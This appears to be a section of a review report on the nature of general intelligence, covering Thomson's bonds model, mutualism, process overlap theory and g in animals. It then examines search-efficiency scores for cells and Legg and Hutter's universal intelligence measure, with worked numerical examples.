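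Spearman objected that high correlations would require each test to use nearly the whole mind. In one of Thomson's own examples, two tests that correlate at about 0.75 use five-sixths and two-thirds of all the bonds. Thomson replied that similar tests may draw on only one region of the mind. Jensen and Eysenck (1987) pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few bonds. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should share many bonds.

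Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes the more basic criticism that Thomson's bonds are just "general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces", because any bond can contribute to any test. The algebra partly supports him. If T is the sum of all a person's bonds, a test that uses a share p of the bonds correlates with T at pN / √(pN × N), or √p, which is exactly the test's loading on g. Among people with the same T, the tests should not correlate at all. T therefore does everything in the statistics that g does, but it is a sum and not a single ability, because two people can have the same T with strengths in quite different bonds.

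No analysis of the scores can settle which description is right. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) concludes that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" models (quoted in Kovacs and Conway). A sequel, *Measuring mental capacity*, adds that the models still give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

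### Whether g is a statistical artefact

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, or mistaking a mathematical abstraction for a thing in the head. He relied on Thurstone's point that several factors of similar size can describe the same scores equally well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a related charge in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), where he simulated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, as much as g does in many real test batteries.

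Shalizi also simulated Thomson's model, with 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of these contributed to all 11 tests. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and by a standard statistical check, no second factor was needed. The share in this first run was higher than usual. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29%, but no single ability was important in any of them.

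*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blogger's reply to Shalizi, cites an analysis by Carroll in which g accounted for 59% of the variance that the tests had in common, a larger share than nine narrower factors combined. This does not refute Shalizi's argument, because the simulations also produce a large first factor. Shalizi concedes another weakness of the simulations, which is that their scores fit a single factor too well, whereas real test batteries need several.

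Shalizi also suspects that the correlations themselves are partly a product of test design, because publishers accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. The evidence is against this being the full explanation. Kovacs and Conway point to tests of working memory, such as reading sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each. Psychologists never required these tests to correlate with one another, but they do. Thurstone's readers were also free to look for uncorrelated "stunts" of any kind. Thomson noted that correlations cannot be mostly negative, because two rankings of the same people can be exact opposites, but a third cannot be the opposite of both. For 11 tests, the average correlation cannot be lower than −0.1. It could still be zero, but the real average is well above that.

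So neither the correlations nor g, as a summary of them, is an artefact. Gould and Shalizi are right that the summary does not show what causes the correlations. Shalizi's students analyse data on cars, in which the main factor correlates positively with price, weight, length, engine size and horsepower, and amounts to the size of the car. Large cars do tend to have more of all these things, but no component called "size" makes their engines powerful.

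### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's bonds do not interact. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), the correlations come entirely from interaction. The starting point is a comparison with lakes. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plants, factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but biologists would explain it by the way water, plants and animals affect one another. Mental abilities may do the same. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The authors call this mutualism, and they use an equation from population biology:

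dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability i grows, and xᵢ is its present level. The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, which depends on limited resources such as the size of the neural system behind it. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that ability i gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Without help, the equation describes growth that is fast at first and stops at Kᵢ. With help, it stops at a higher level:

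xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The main simulation had 16 abilities, an average K of 3 and a value of 0.05 for every Mᵢⱼ. An average ability then settled at 12, since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. The values of K were independent, so people with a high limit for memory were no more likely than others to have a high limit for language. But raising the limit for memory by 1 raised memory by about 1.14 and each of the other 15 abilities by about 0.19. This spillover produced correlations of about 0.5 between all the abilities, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The results looked almost the same as those of a second simulation, in which the abilities did not help one another but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if the limits had a common cause.

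Van der Maas and colleagues also produced a hierarchy like that of CHC theory. They divided the 16 abilities into four groups, made abilities help each other strongly within groups (0.08) and weakly between them (0.02), and obtained four group factors with a general factor above them. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when almost a fifth of the interactions were harmful, as when learning chess takes time away from learning other things.

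However, the correlations the model predicts depend heavily on the average amount of help. With 16 equally helpful abilities, the equation implies correlations of about 0.14 when each Mᵢⱼ is 0.03, but 0.99 when it is 0.065. Above 0.067, the abilities grow without limit. A full defence of mutualism would require explaining why the real values fall within such a narrow range.

### Shared processes as a bottleneck

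Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea that tests overlap. In their process overlap theory, the overlap consists mainly of executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress wrong responses. One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, where the test-taker has to choose the next number from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 first, but it isn't an option, so they have to suppress it and find another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Puzzles with shapes or words often require the same kind of suppression.

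The theory treats each item on a test as a set of hurdles, one for each domain involved, such as executive, verbal or spatial. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle:

P(correct) = P(executive) × P(verbal) × P(spatial) × …

P(domain) = e^S / (1 + e^S), where S = Σ a(θ − b)

Here θ is the person's level on one process in the domain, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger people from weaker ones. The sum runs over the processes in that domain, so a strong process can make up for a weak one within it, but a strong verbal domain can't make up for a weak executive one.

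Suppose two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of passing the verbal part of an item with only a verbal and an executive part. If each has a 0.95 chance of passing the executive part, their chances of passing both are about 0.86 and 0.57. If each has only a 0.3 chance on the executive part, those chances fall to 0.27 and 0.18, and the difference in verbal ability matters much less. Executive processes limit performance on tests of every kind, so the scores correlate.

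On this theory, g is a result of the correlations, not their cause. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises facts such as a person's income and education but does not cause them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore redefine IQ as an index of specific abilities. They have also used their equation to simulate scores without any general ability, and found that a general-factor model fits those scores.

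*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), a published reply, makes a fair claim in its title, because processes that affect nearly every test are close to being a common cause. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several such processes, because different tests of executive functions correlate only weakly with one another. The pattern that Sarraf and colleagues described in 2026 is a harder problem for process overlap theory. If g reflects mostly executive processes, reasoning tests should have the highest loadings, but vocabulary and other knowledge tests often do.

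### The case for a common cause

The main candidates for a physical common cause are the size, wiring and speed of the brain. Tredoux cites Haier's figure of about 0.4 for the correlation between brain size and intelligence among adults. Differences in brain size could therefore account for about 16% (0.4 squared) of the differences in intelligence. Kovacs and Conway report a corresponding figure of 10% for the condition of the white matter, the fibres that connect the brain's regions. These associations leave most of g unexplained.

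Speed has been a popular explanation of g because people with higher g react faster in simple tasks. But Larson and Alderton found in 1990 that a person's slowest reactions correlated with g almost twice as strongly as the fastest ones. If g were simply the speed of the nervous system, the fastest reactions should correlate with it at least as strongly. The finding fits better with lapses of attention, and therefore with process overlap theory. In a later study of word recall, Thomas Coyle found no such difference between best and worst performance among people in the top 1% of intelligence, who presumably have few lapses.

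Defenders of g also appeal to genetics. Van der Maas and colleagues give heritabilities of 0.5 to 0.8 from twin studies, meaning that genetic differences account for 50 to 80% of the variance in scores. Shalizi prefers an estimate of 0.34 and argues that even a high figure would prove little. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, but it is not a meaningful trait. A sum of thousands of independent, partly heritable bonds would likewise be heritable.

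Jensen had better genetic evidence than this. Across several data sets, tests' loadings on g correlated above 0.5 with their heritability. To reproduce this with mutualism, Van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on different abilities correlate at least weakly, which they acknowledge undermines the idea of their model. Such a correlation suggests that some genes affect many abilities, but it is not evidence for one dominant cause, since researchers have found no single gene with a strong effect on IQ. The explanations can also be true together. The mutualism equation allows abilities to have correlated limits and also to help each other, and Kovacs and Conway leave room for other sources of g, including white matter.

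### Where the explanations predict different things

*Development.* If mutualism is correct, children with large vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning than other children, and children who reason well should gain more in vocabulary. A simple g model has neither effect, because all abilities just follow g. Researchers who tested the same young people twice found both effects, and mutualism described the changes better than g did. This is good evidence that abilities improve one another, but it covers only two abilities and does not show that the effects are large enough to explain all the correlations. Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding is less useful. She reported almost no correlation between test results in the first three years of life and at 18. Mutualism can explain this, but early scores predicted later ones just as poorly when van der Maas and colleagues simulated growth with correlated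 limits.

*Brain injury.* An injury to one part of the brain can damage a person's spatial abilities and leave the verbal ones intact, while an injury elsewhere can have the reverse effect. Kovacs and Conway take this as evidence against a general ability, since a person could not lose only one of two skills if both came from the same ability. Jensen and Eysenck used similar cases against Thomson, because damage to bonds that many tests share should lower many scores. Defenders of g can reply that the injury affected a narrower ability, and Thomson could reply that it affected one region of the mind. Process overlap theory can explain these cases without further assumptions, because it already has separate verbal and spatial processes.

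Sampling and mutualism both suggest that practice on one task should improve performance on related ones. In the training that Gignac and Szodorai cite, practice at remembering digits did not improve even memory for letters. A g theorist would expect this result if practice improves the skill and leaves g unchanged. The result is weaker evidence against mutualism than against sampling, because mutualism concerns years of growth in childhood, not an adult's practice at one task.

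Changes in scores over generations are harder to explain with g. Flynn found gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests such as Raven's, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A rise in one general ability should have raised scores on all of these tests. Some g theorists reply that the gains were in narrower abilities, but this is hard to reconcile with the view that fluid reasoning, which Raven's test measures, is nearly identical to g.

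*Ability level.* Process overlap theory implies that tests correlate more strongly among people with weaker executive processes, for the reason given in the worked example above. Kovacs and Conway cite many studies in which g accounted for more variance in groups with lower scores. Van der Maas and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that nobody had replicated the effect consistently. Mutualism produces a complicated pattern that depends on age as well as ability. Researchers can't use the effect to choose between the theories until its size is clearer.

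This evidence counts against a single ability that people use on every test. It supports the explanations that tests overlap and that abilities strengthen each other, but it does not rule out one or more common causes of moderate strength.

### Beings built differently

How far g applies beyond people depends on what causes it. If g is a property of human brains, such as the condition of the white matter, a computer program has no counterpart, and a bird has one only if biologists can identify and measure the same property in its brain. If g arises because abilities strengthen one another as a person develops, a group of machines whose builders add each skill separately need not have a general factor. Process overlap theory ties g to limited executive processes, so a system without those limits might have no g, or one that reflects a different bottleneck.

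Thomson's model applies most widely, because it implies a general factor in any varied population whose members use overlapping sets of parts to do many tasks. So finding a general factor in another species, such as ravens, would be weak evidence that the species has the same ability as people, since the bonds being summed would be different.

Gignac and Szodorai describe artificial general intelligence as the variance shared by AI systems' performances on different tasks. Any population whose scores on different tasks correlate positively will have such a general factor, so finding one in AI systems would not show that it has the same cause as in people. The factor would rank AI systems against one another, as g ranks people. To place a program and a child on one scale, researchers would also need evidence that the same tests measure the same thing in both.

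## Whether animals, plants and cells can be ranked on one scale

Researchers have looked for general intelligence in animals in two ways. Some give several tests to many members of one species to see whether individuals that do well on one test also do well on the others. Others compare species to see whether the same ones do best across tests. Finding the first pattern does not show whether the second exists. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the general factor (g) describes a population. A general factor in mice would therefore rank mice against one another but not against pigeons.

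### General factors within a species

Most of the evidence comes from mice. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) describes an experiment in which 56 mice took five learning tests, including telling smells apart, finding their way and learning to fear a signal. Scores on all the tests correlated positively, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the differences between the mice.

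That figure looks much like the human one, but it is easy to misread. Most animal studies use principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis in which the main component always accounts for at least an equal share of the variance. With five unrelated tests, it would still account for 20%. If every pair of tests correlates at r, then k tests give a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tests, 38% therefore corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.22, compared with 0.42 for the four invented human tests earlier in this report.

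In 2006, Matzel's group checked whether some mice did badly on every test because they were timid or sluggish, which would also produce a general factor. The group took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, such as running speed, balance and reactions to stress, and found that general activity, physical ability and fear did not explain the factor. In another experiment, a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their test scores. Mice with high scores were also better at simple reasoning, such as working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item stood for.

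Results from other animals are mixed. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, a single factor fits the results from most bird species tested, as it does in mice, but the song sparrow results needed two. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports correlations between −0.17 and 0.24 among four abilities in pheasants. The first component accounted for 35% of the variance, but four unrelated tests would have given at least 25%, and one ability loaded on it in the opposite direction from the rest.

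Two research groups gave chimpanzees versions of the same test battery and reached opposite conclusions about whether a general factor underlies their scores. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, but no general factor. In 2014 Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, and the results were stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Part of the disagreement comes from Thurstone's problem, that the same correlations fit several descriptions. When Hopkins's group described its data with several factors of similar importance, the general factor seemed to disappear. Herrmann's group also found no general factor in 105 two-year-old children, so its negative result may be due more to the battery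 than to anything about chimpanzees.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They rightly call this relatively weak support for general intelligence, because a correlation of 0.185 means that one test accounts for about 3% of the variance in another. But if five tests all correlated at 0.185, their first component would account for 35% of the variance, close to the 38% in Sauce and Matzel's mice. The optimists and the sceptics have therefore found much the same thing, though it sounds stronger when reported as the first component's share of the variance than as an average correlation.

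Unreliable tests probably make the average correlation look smaller than it is. An animal may get only a few trials and be hungry or distracted on the day. If the scores from repeating each test correlated at only 0.5 with the first set, Spearman's correction would double the average to 0.37. Even then, the correlations might come from one simple process. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, mentions the criticism that several animal tests may all depend on associative learning, the ability to link a signal with a reward. A battery of such tests would yield a general factor even in animals with no broader ability.

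### Comparing species

Researchers can compare species by testing whether those that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, covering nine procedures such as reaching round obstacles, using tools and learning that a different choice is now rewarded. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and great apes did better than all the other primates. In a later analysis, Deaner's group found that overall brain size predicted the ranking better than the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body.

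In 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland counted published reports of behaviour in 62 primate species, including inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance. It correlated with brain size and with Deaner's ranking, which came from experiments on captive animals. This agreement between two very different kinds of evidence is the best reason to think that primate species differ in something general.

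The largest experiment, reported by MacLean and colleagues in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), went beyond primates and tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to reach into an opaque cylinder from the side, then had to do the same with a transparent one despite the temptation to grab directly at the visible food. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. *The comparative science of "self-control"*, a critical review, argues that these results do not explain how self-control evolved. The results are also weak evidence for general intelligence, because both tasks test whether an animal can suppress an obvious response.

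The brain-volume result has held up poorly outside monkeys and apes. MacLean's group itself found no significant correlation among the other mammals. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the task with the moved food and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. This is weak evidence about birds, since the test had scores from just three bird species. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* tested more birds on the cylinder task and found that the three species in its title did as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains.

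*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that large bodies need more of the brain's processing capacity, so of two species with equal brains, the smaller-bodied one should have more capacity to spare. It may not be enough to rank species by absolute brain size or encephalization quotient alone.

A pattern across species can even reverse within a single species. MacLean and colleagues found that species with more varied diets had better self-control, but pheasants that did worse on similar tasks had more varied diets, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*.

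Comparisons with people also complicate a single ranking. Herrmann's group gave 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, but the children did much better on social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's group took this as evidence against a general difference in intelligence, which should have put the children ahead on both. An adult would beat a chimpanzee at the physical tasks as well, so the result is better evidence of which skills develop first in children than of how grown people compare with chimpanzees.

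### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1982 the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, so that a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He made an exception for humans because of language. He accepted that species get different results on tests, but argued that the differences can have many causes besides intelligence. He called these causes contextual variables, and they include eyesight, hunger, fear, and whether an animal's body suits the apparatus.

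Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute because it is a claim that no difference exists. When one species fails a test that another passes, a researcher can offer better food, improve the lighting or build an easier lever. If the animals then succeed, Macphail was right about that test. If they still fail, some contextual variable nobody has thought of may be responsible, and no finite series of experiments can rule out every such variable.

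When a species does badly on a test, it has often proved reasonable to explain the result by how poorly the task suits that species. Most apes do not reliably follow a human pointing gesture to hidden food, but dogs and other domesticated animals do. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, observe that wild apes compete for food and rarely inform one another about it, so they have no use for the gesture. Apes with long experience of people can learn to follow it. Parrots tolerate long delays for a better reward, as great apes and crows do, yet have trouble with the transparent cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questions whether the task suits them.

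Contextual factors could explain Deaner's results only if they favoured great apes on nine procedures in many laboratories. They might, since apes have skilful hands and captive apes are used to people, but that would not explain why the ranking also agrees with reports of spontaneous behaviour. Macphail's hypothesis therefore looks doubtful for primates. There is no comparable evidence against it for goldfish and pigeons, whose bodies and ways of life differ much more than those of primates.

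### Ants, nutcrackers and octopuses

Bräuer and colleagues also object to ranking, arguing that researchers choose tests on which people excel and then expect the skills to go together in other species as they do in people. In their view, following a pointing finger, using tools and taking another's perspective evolved separately, wherever a species needed them, so a species can be outstanding at one and poor at another.

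Intelligence pluralists argue that no ranking could be neutral. The desert ant navigates by tracking distance and direction, which suits open desert but not forest. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists must therefore accept either that no strategy is best overall, or that the best one depends on the setting and so is not universal. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, remembers thousands of places where it has stored seeds, while birds that do not store food manage with other methods. Anyone who ranks these animals has to decide how much weight the test should give to navigating desert, navigating forest and finding stored food.

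Ranking an octopus requires deciding what to rank, because much of its neural processing takes place in its arms, which act partly on their own. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists must either deny that this processing counts as intelligence or give up the idea that intelligence consists of one central procedure.

Realists reply, as they do about the ant, that different methods can solve the same abstract problem. On this view the octopus is a single problem-solver whose parts are spread out, much as a company can make one decision in several offices. Realists can also define the best strategy relative to what an animal has to work with. This keeps a universal standard but produces two rankings, one by how much an animal can do and one by how close it comes to the best its own brain allows. An ant might rank above a person on the second while ranking far below on the first.

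Oldenburg and colleagues support the pluralist answer, that the shared problem exists only in an observer's description, by arguing that ants are following chemical gradients that happened to help their ancestors survive. This is hard to reconcile with their own example, since an ant that measures distance and direction is not following a scent. A well-known experiment also favours the realists. If someone picks up a desert ant on its way home and sets it down elsewhere, it walks the distance and direction that would have led from the original spot to the nest, then searches for a nest that is not there. The ant would make this error about where its nest is whether or not anyone was watching.

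Different animals can share a problem, and two navigators can be compared by how near they get to home. But pluralists can still argue that this doesn't show how to weigh one problem against another, such as navigating accurately against remembering where seeds are hidden. People can rank two species without choosing weights when one does at least as well as the other on everything, as great apes nearly do compared with lemurs. They can't rank an ape and a nutcracker this way, because each does better than the other on some problems.

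Oldenburg and colleagues largely accept the objection that pluralism makes every surviving species intelligent, even a tapeworm, and suggest that it may be more useful to ask how dangerous, efficient or innovative one organism is compared with another. A pluralist could instead require flexibility. Bräuer and colleagues stress that individuals behave flexibly rather than relying only on fixed strategies, a condition that excludes thick fur and a hard shell even though they help an animal survive. The objection therefore rules out defining intelligence as any successful adaptation, but it does not refute the claim that there are several intelligences. But flexibility comes in degrees, so a pluralist who uses it to decide which organisms are intelligent has to explain why it cannot also be used to rank them.

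### Plants and single cells

Some biologists think that plants and cells are intelligent too. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light, and grew towards the breeze when the light was off. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants in 2020 and found no sign of learning. A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues similarly concluded that evidence of associative learning in bacteria and other single-celled organisms was limited and that some of it had failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin, who defend the intelligence of cells, cite this review in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*.

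The philosopher Fred Adams objects more fundamentally that words such as "learning" and "decision" change their meaning when biologists apply them to cells. He argues that cognition requires internal states that represent something in a particular way and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with evidence from flatworms, which can regrow a severed head. Researchers altered the pattern of electrical voltages in worms that still looked normal and had one head. When they cut these worms, the pieces grew two heads. The voltage pattern thus seems to store how many heads to grow after an injury, not how many there are now. That meets part of Adams's requirement, though he could say that instructions for building a body are not a belief about it.

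Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to get past the argument about words with a measurement. They define intelligence as search efficiency, or how much less effort an organism needs to reach a goal than a blind search would:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy the organism uses to reach the goal, and τ_blind is the average for a random walk that faces the same obstacles. An organism with a K of 0 performs at chance, and each additional point means it is ten times as efficient. Unlike IQ, the scale has a true zero and is not defined relative to people.

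Their simplest case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which moves towards food by following a chemical signal. The food is 100 micrometres away, or ten times the length of the cell. A cell that wanders at random spreads out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, and needs roughly the square of the distance divided by D:

τ_blind ≈ 100² / D ≈ 250 to 330 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds

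Chis-Ciure and Levin put the time for a cell that follows the signal at 100 seconds. This is 150 to 200 times as fast as a cell moving at random, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for the random walk halves the randomly moving cell's time and lowers K by 0.3, which they regard as a minor change.

The distance matters more, because blind search time grows with the square of the distance, while the time taken by a cell moving steadily towards its goal grows only in proportion to it. If the signal reached ten times as far, the same cell with the same abilities would have a K of about 3.2. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K automatically adjusts for task difficulty, but in this case it does not.

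Their second case depends even more on the description of the problem. Barium destroys the heads of most flatworms exposed to it, but within 37 days the worms grow new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 genes are more or less active in the new heads than before. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find the right combination of ten of them, while 100,000 cells each try one combination every 30 hours. A blind search through all the combinations would take about 1.9 × 10^20 years, which gives K ≈ 21. They call this a conservative estimate, but nobody knows that the number is ten. Their own method gives very different scores for other numbers:

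| Genes that must change together | Time for a blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10^42 years | 44 |

Every row describes the same worm making the same recovery. With two genes, the worm does barely better than chance, and with twenty it does far better than anything in the paper.

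A high K also does not require much intelligence in the ordinary sense. If each of the ten changes helped a little by itself, the cells could find them by trial and error, testing every gene separately in each round and keeping the best change. They would finish in ten rounds, or about 12 days, and have a K of nearly 22, slightly higher than the worm's. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a valley also gets there sooner than a random walk would. Chis-Ciure and Levin can exclude the stone because it has no goal, but someone has to make that judgment before calculating K.

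Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as reliable as its baseline, but they see an advantage in making researchers state their assumptions. Their point holds when two organisms face the same problem with the same baseline, because K then shows which one solves it more efficiently. But the amoeba's score of 2 and the flatworm's 21 come from different problems, so the difference between them does not show that the worm is more intelligent.

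## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Chis-Ciure and Levin's scores depend on which problem someone chooses. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this choice by including every problem a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from their informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns it into a formula that gives any agent a number between 0 and 1, which they call universal intelligence.

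### From the definition to the formula

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, an agent is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment is a similar function that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons, because the definition doesn't depend on what is inside it.

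Legg and Hutter use the reward in place of a goal because they could not assume that every agent understands instructions. They borrowed the method from animal trainers, who give a dog a treat when it does the right trick. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, guessing two heads would win 81% of the time, and a good agent would notice the bias after some rounds and switch.

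Agents can also differ in patience. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after round 640 the explorer is ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by including only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, however long the agent continues. An agent's value V in an environment is its expected total reward there.

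The last step is to combine the values. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the weight, so the universal intelligence of an agent π is

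Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all computable environments μ with limited total reward.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but a test-taker who answers 58 gets no credit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this justification but welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments.

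### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Agent B scores 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/32 = 0.231. Agent A therefore ranks higher, although it fails completely in two of the three environments.

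Specialists usually do worse than agent A, whose speciality happens to be simple. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a very simple learning program, which records what reward followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding one. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score because it maximises what the formula measures. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human brain may be so specialised for information from the human senses that some learning algorithms would score higher.

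### Tests that approximate the measure

No program can calculate K for every environment. Such a program would have to determine which shorter programs produce the same environment, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. AIXI cannot be built for the same reason.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that a program could exploit, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every test.

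Legg and Veness (2011) approximated the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic commands, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. They did not need to calculate K, because random generation produces short programs more often than long ones. They discarded programs that ran too long and ran each of the others twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

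Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the two researchers expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. The measure can therefore produce sensible rankings, at least among learning agents whose order experts could already guess.

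A comparison with people is less encouraging. Legg and Veness report that another group tested people and a basic learning algorithm in small artificial environments, and the people did no better. They suspect that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms. This is plausible, but their own test may have the same problem, because many of its environments with programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them when they inspected them. If people really scored the same as a basic learning algorithm, the measure would miss a very clear difference in intelligence.

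### Dependence on the reference machine

An environment that takes 2 bits to describe on one computer might take 5 on another. Suppose another reference machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments in the example. The agents perform as before, but agent A now scores 1 × 1/32 = 0.031 and agent B scores 0.4 × 1/32 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/4 = 0.363, so B now leads.

Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. They noted that complexities can differ only by a limited amount between two machines, because each machine can run a translation program that makes it imitate the other. If the longer of the two translation programs has c bits, no complexity changes by more than c bits. But a change of c bits can multiply a weight by 2^c. The swap in the example requires only 3 bits, and 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2008) proved that the measure is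 biased without some constraint on the choice of machine.

Hutter later helped prove how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so on that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable strategy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

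Another of their theorems shows that when the tasks include all computable environments, the ranking of agents always depends on the weights. An agent that does better than another in some environments must do worse in others, because for any two agents that make different choices, some environment rewards the choice of one and punishes the choice of the other.

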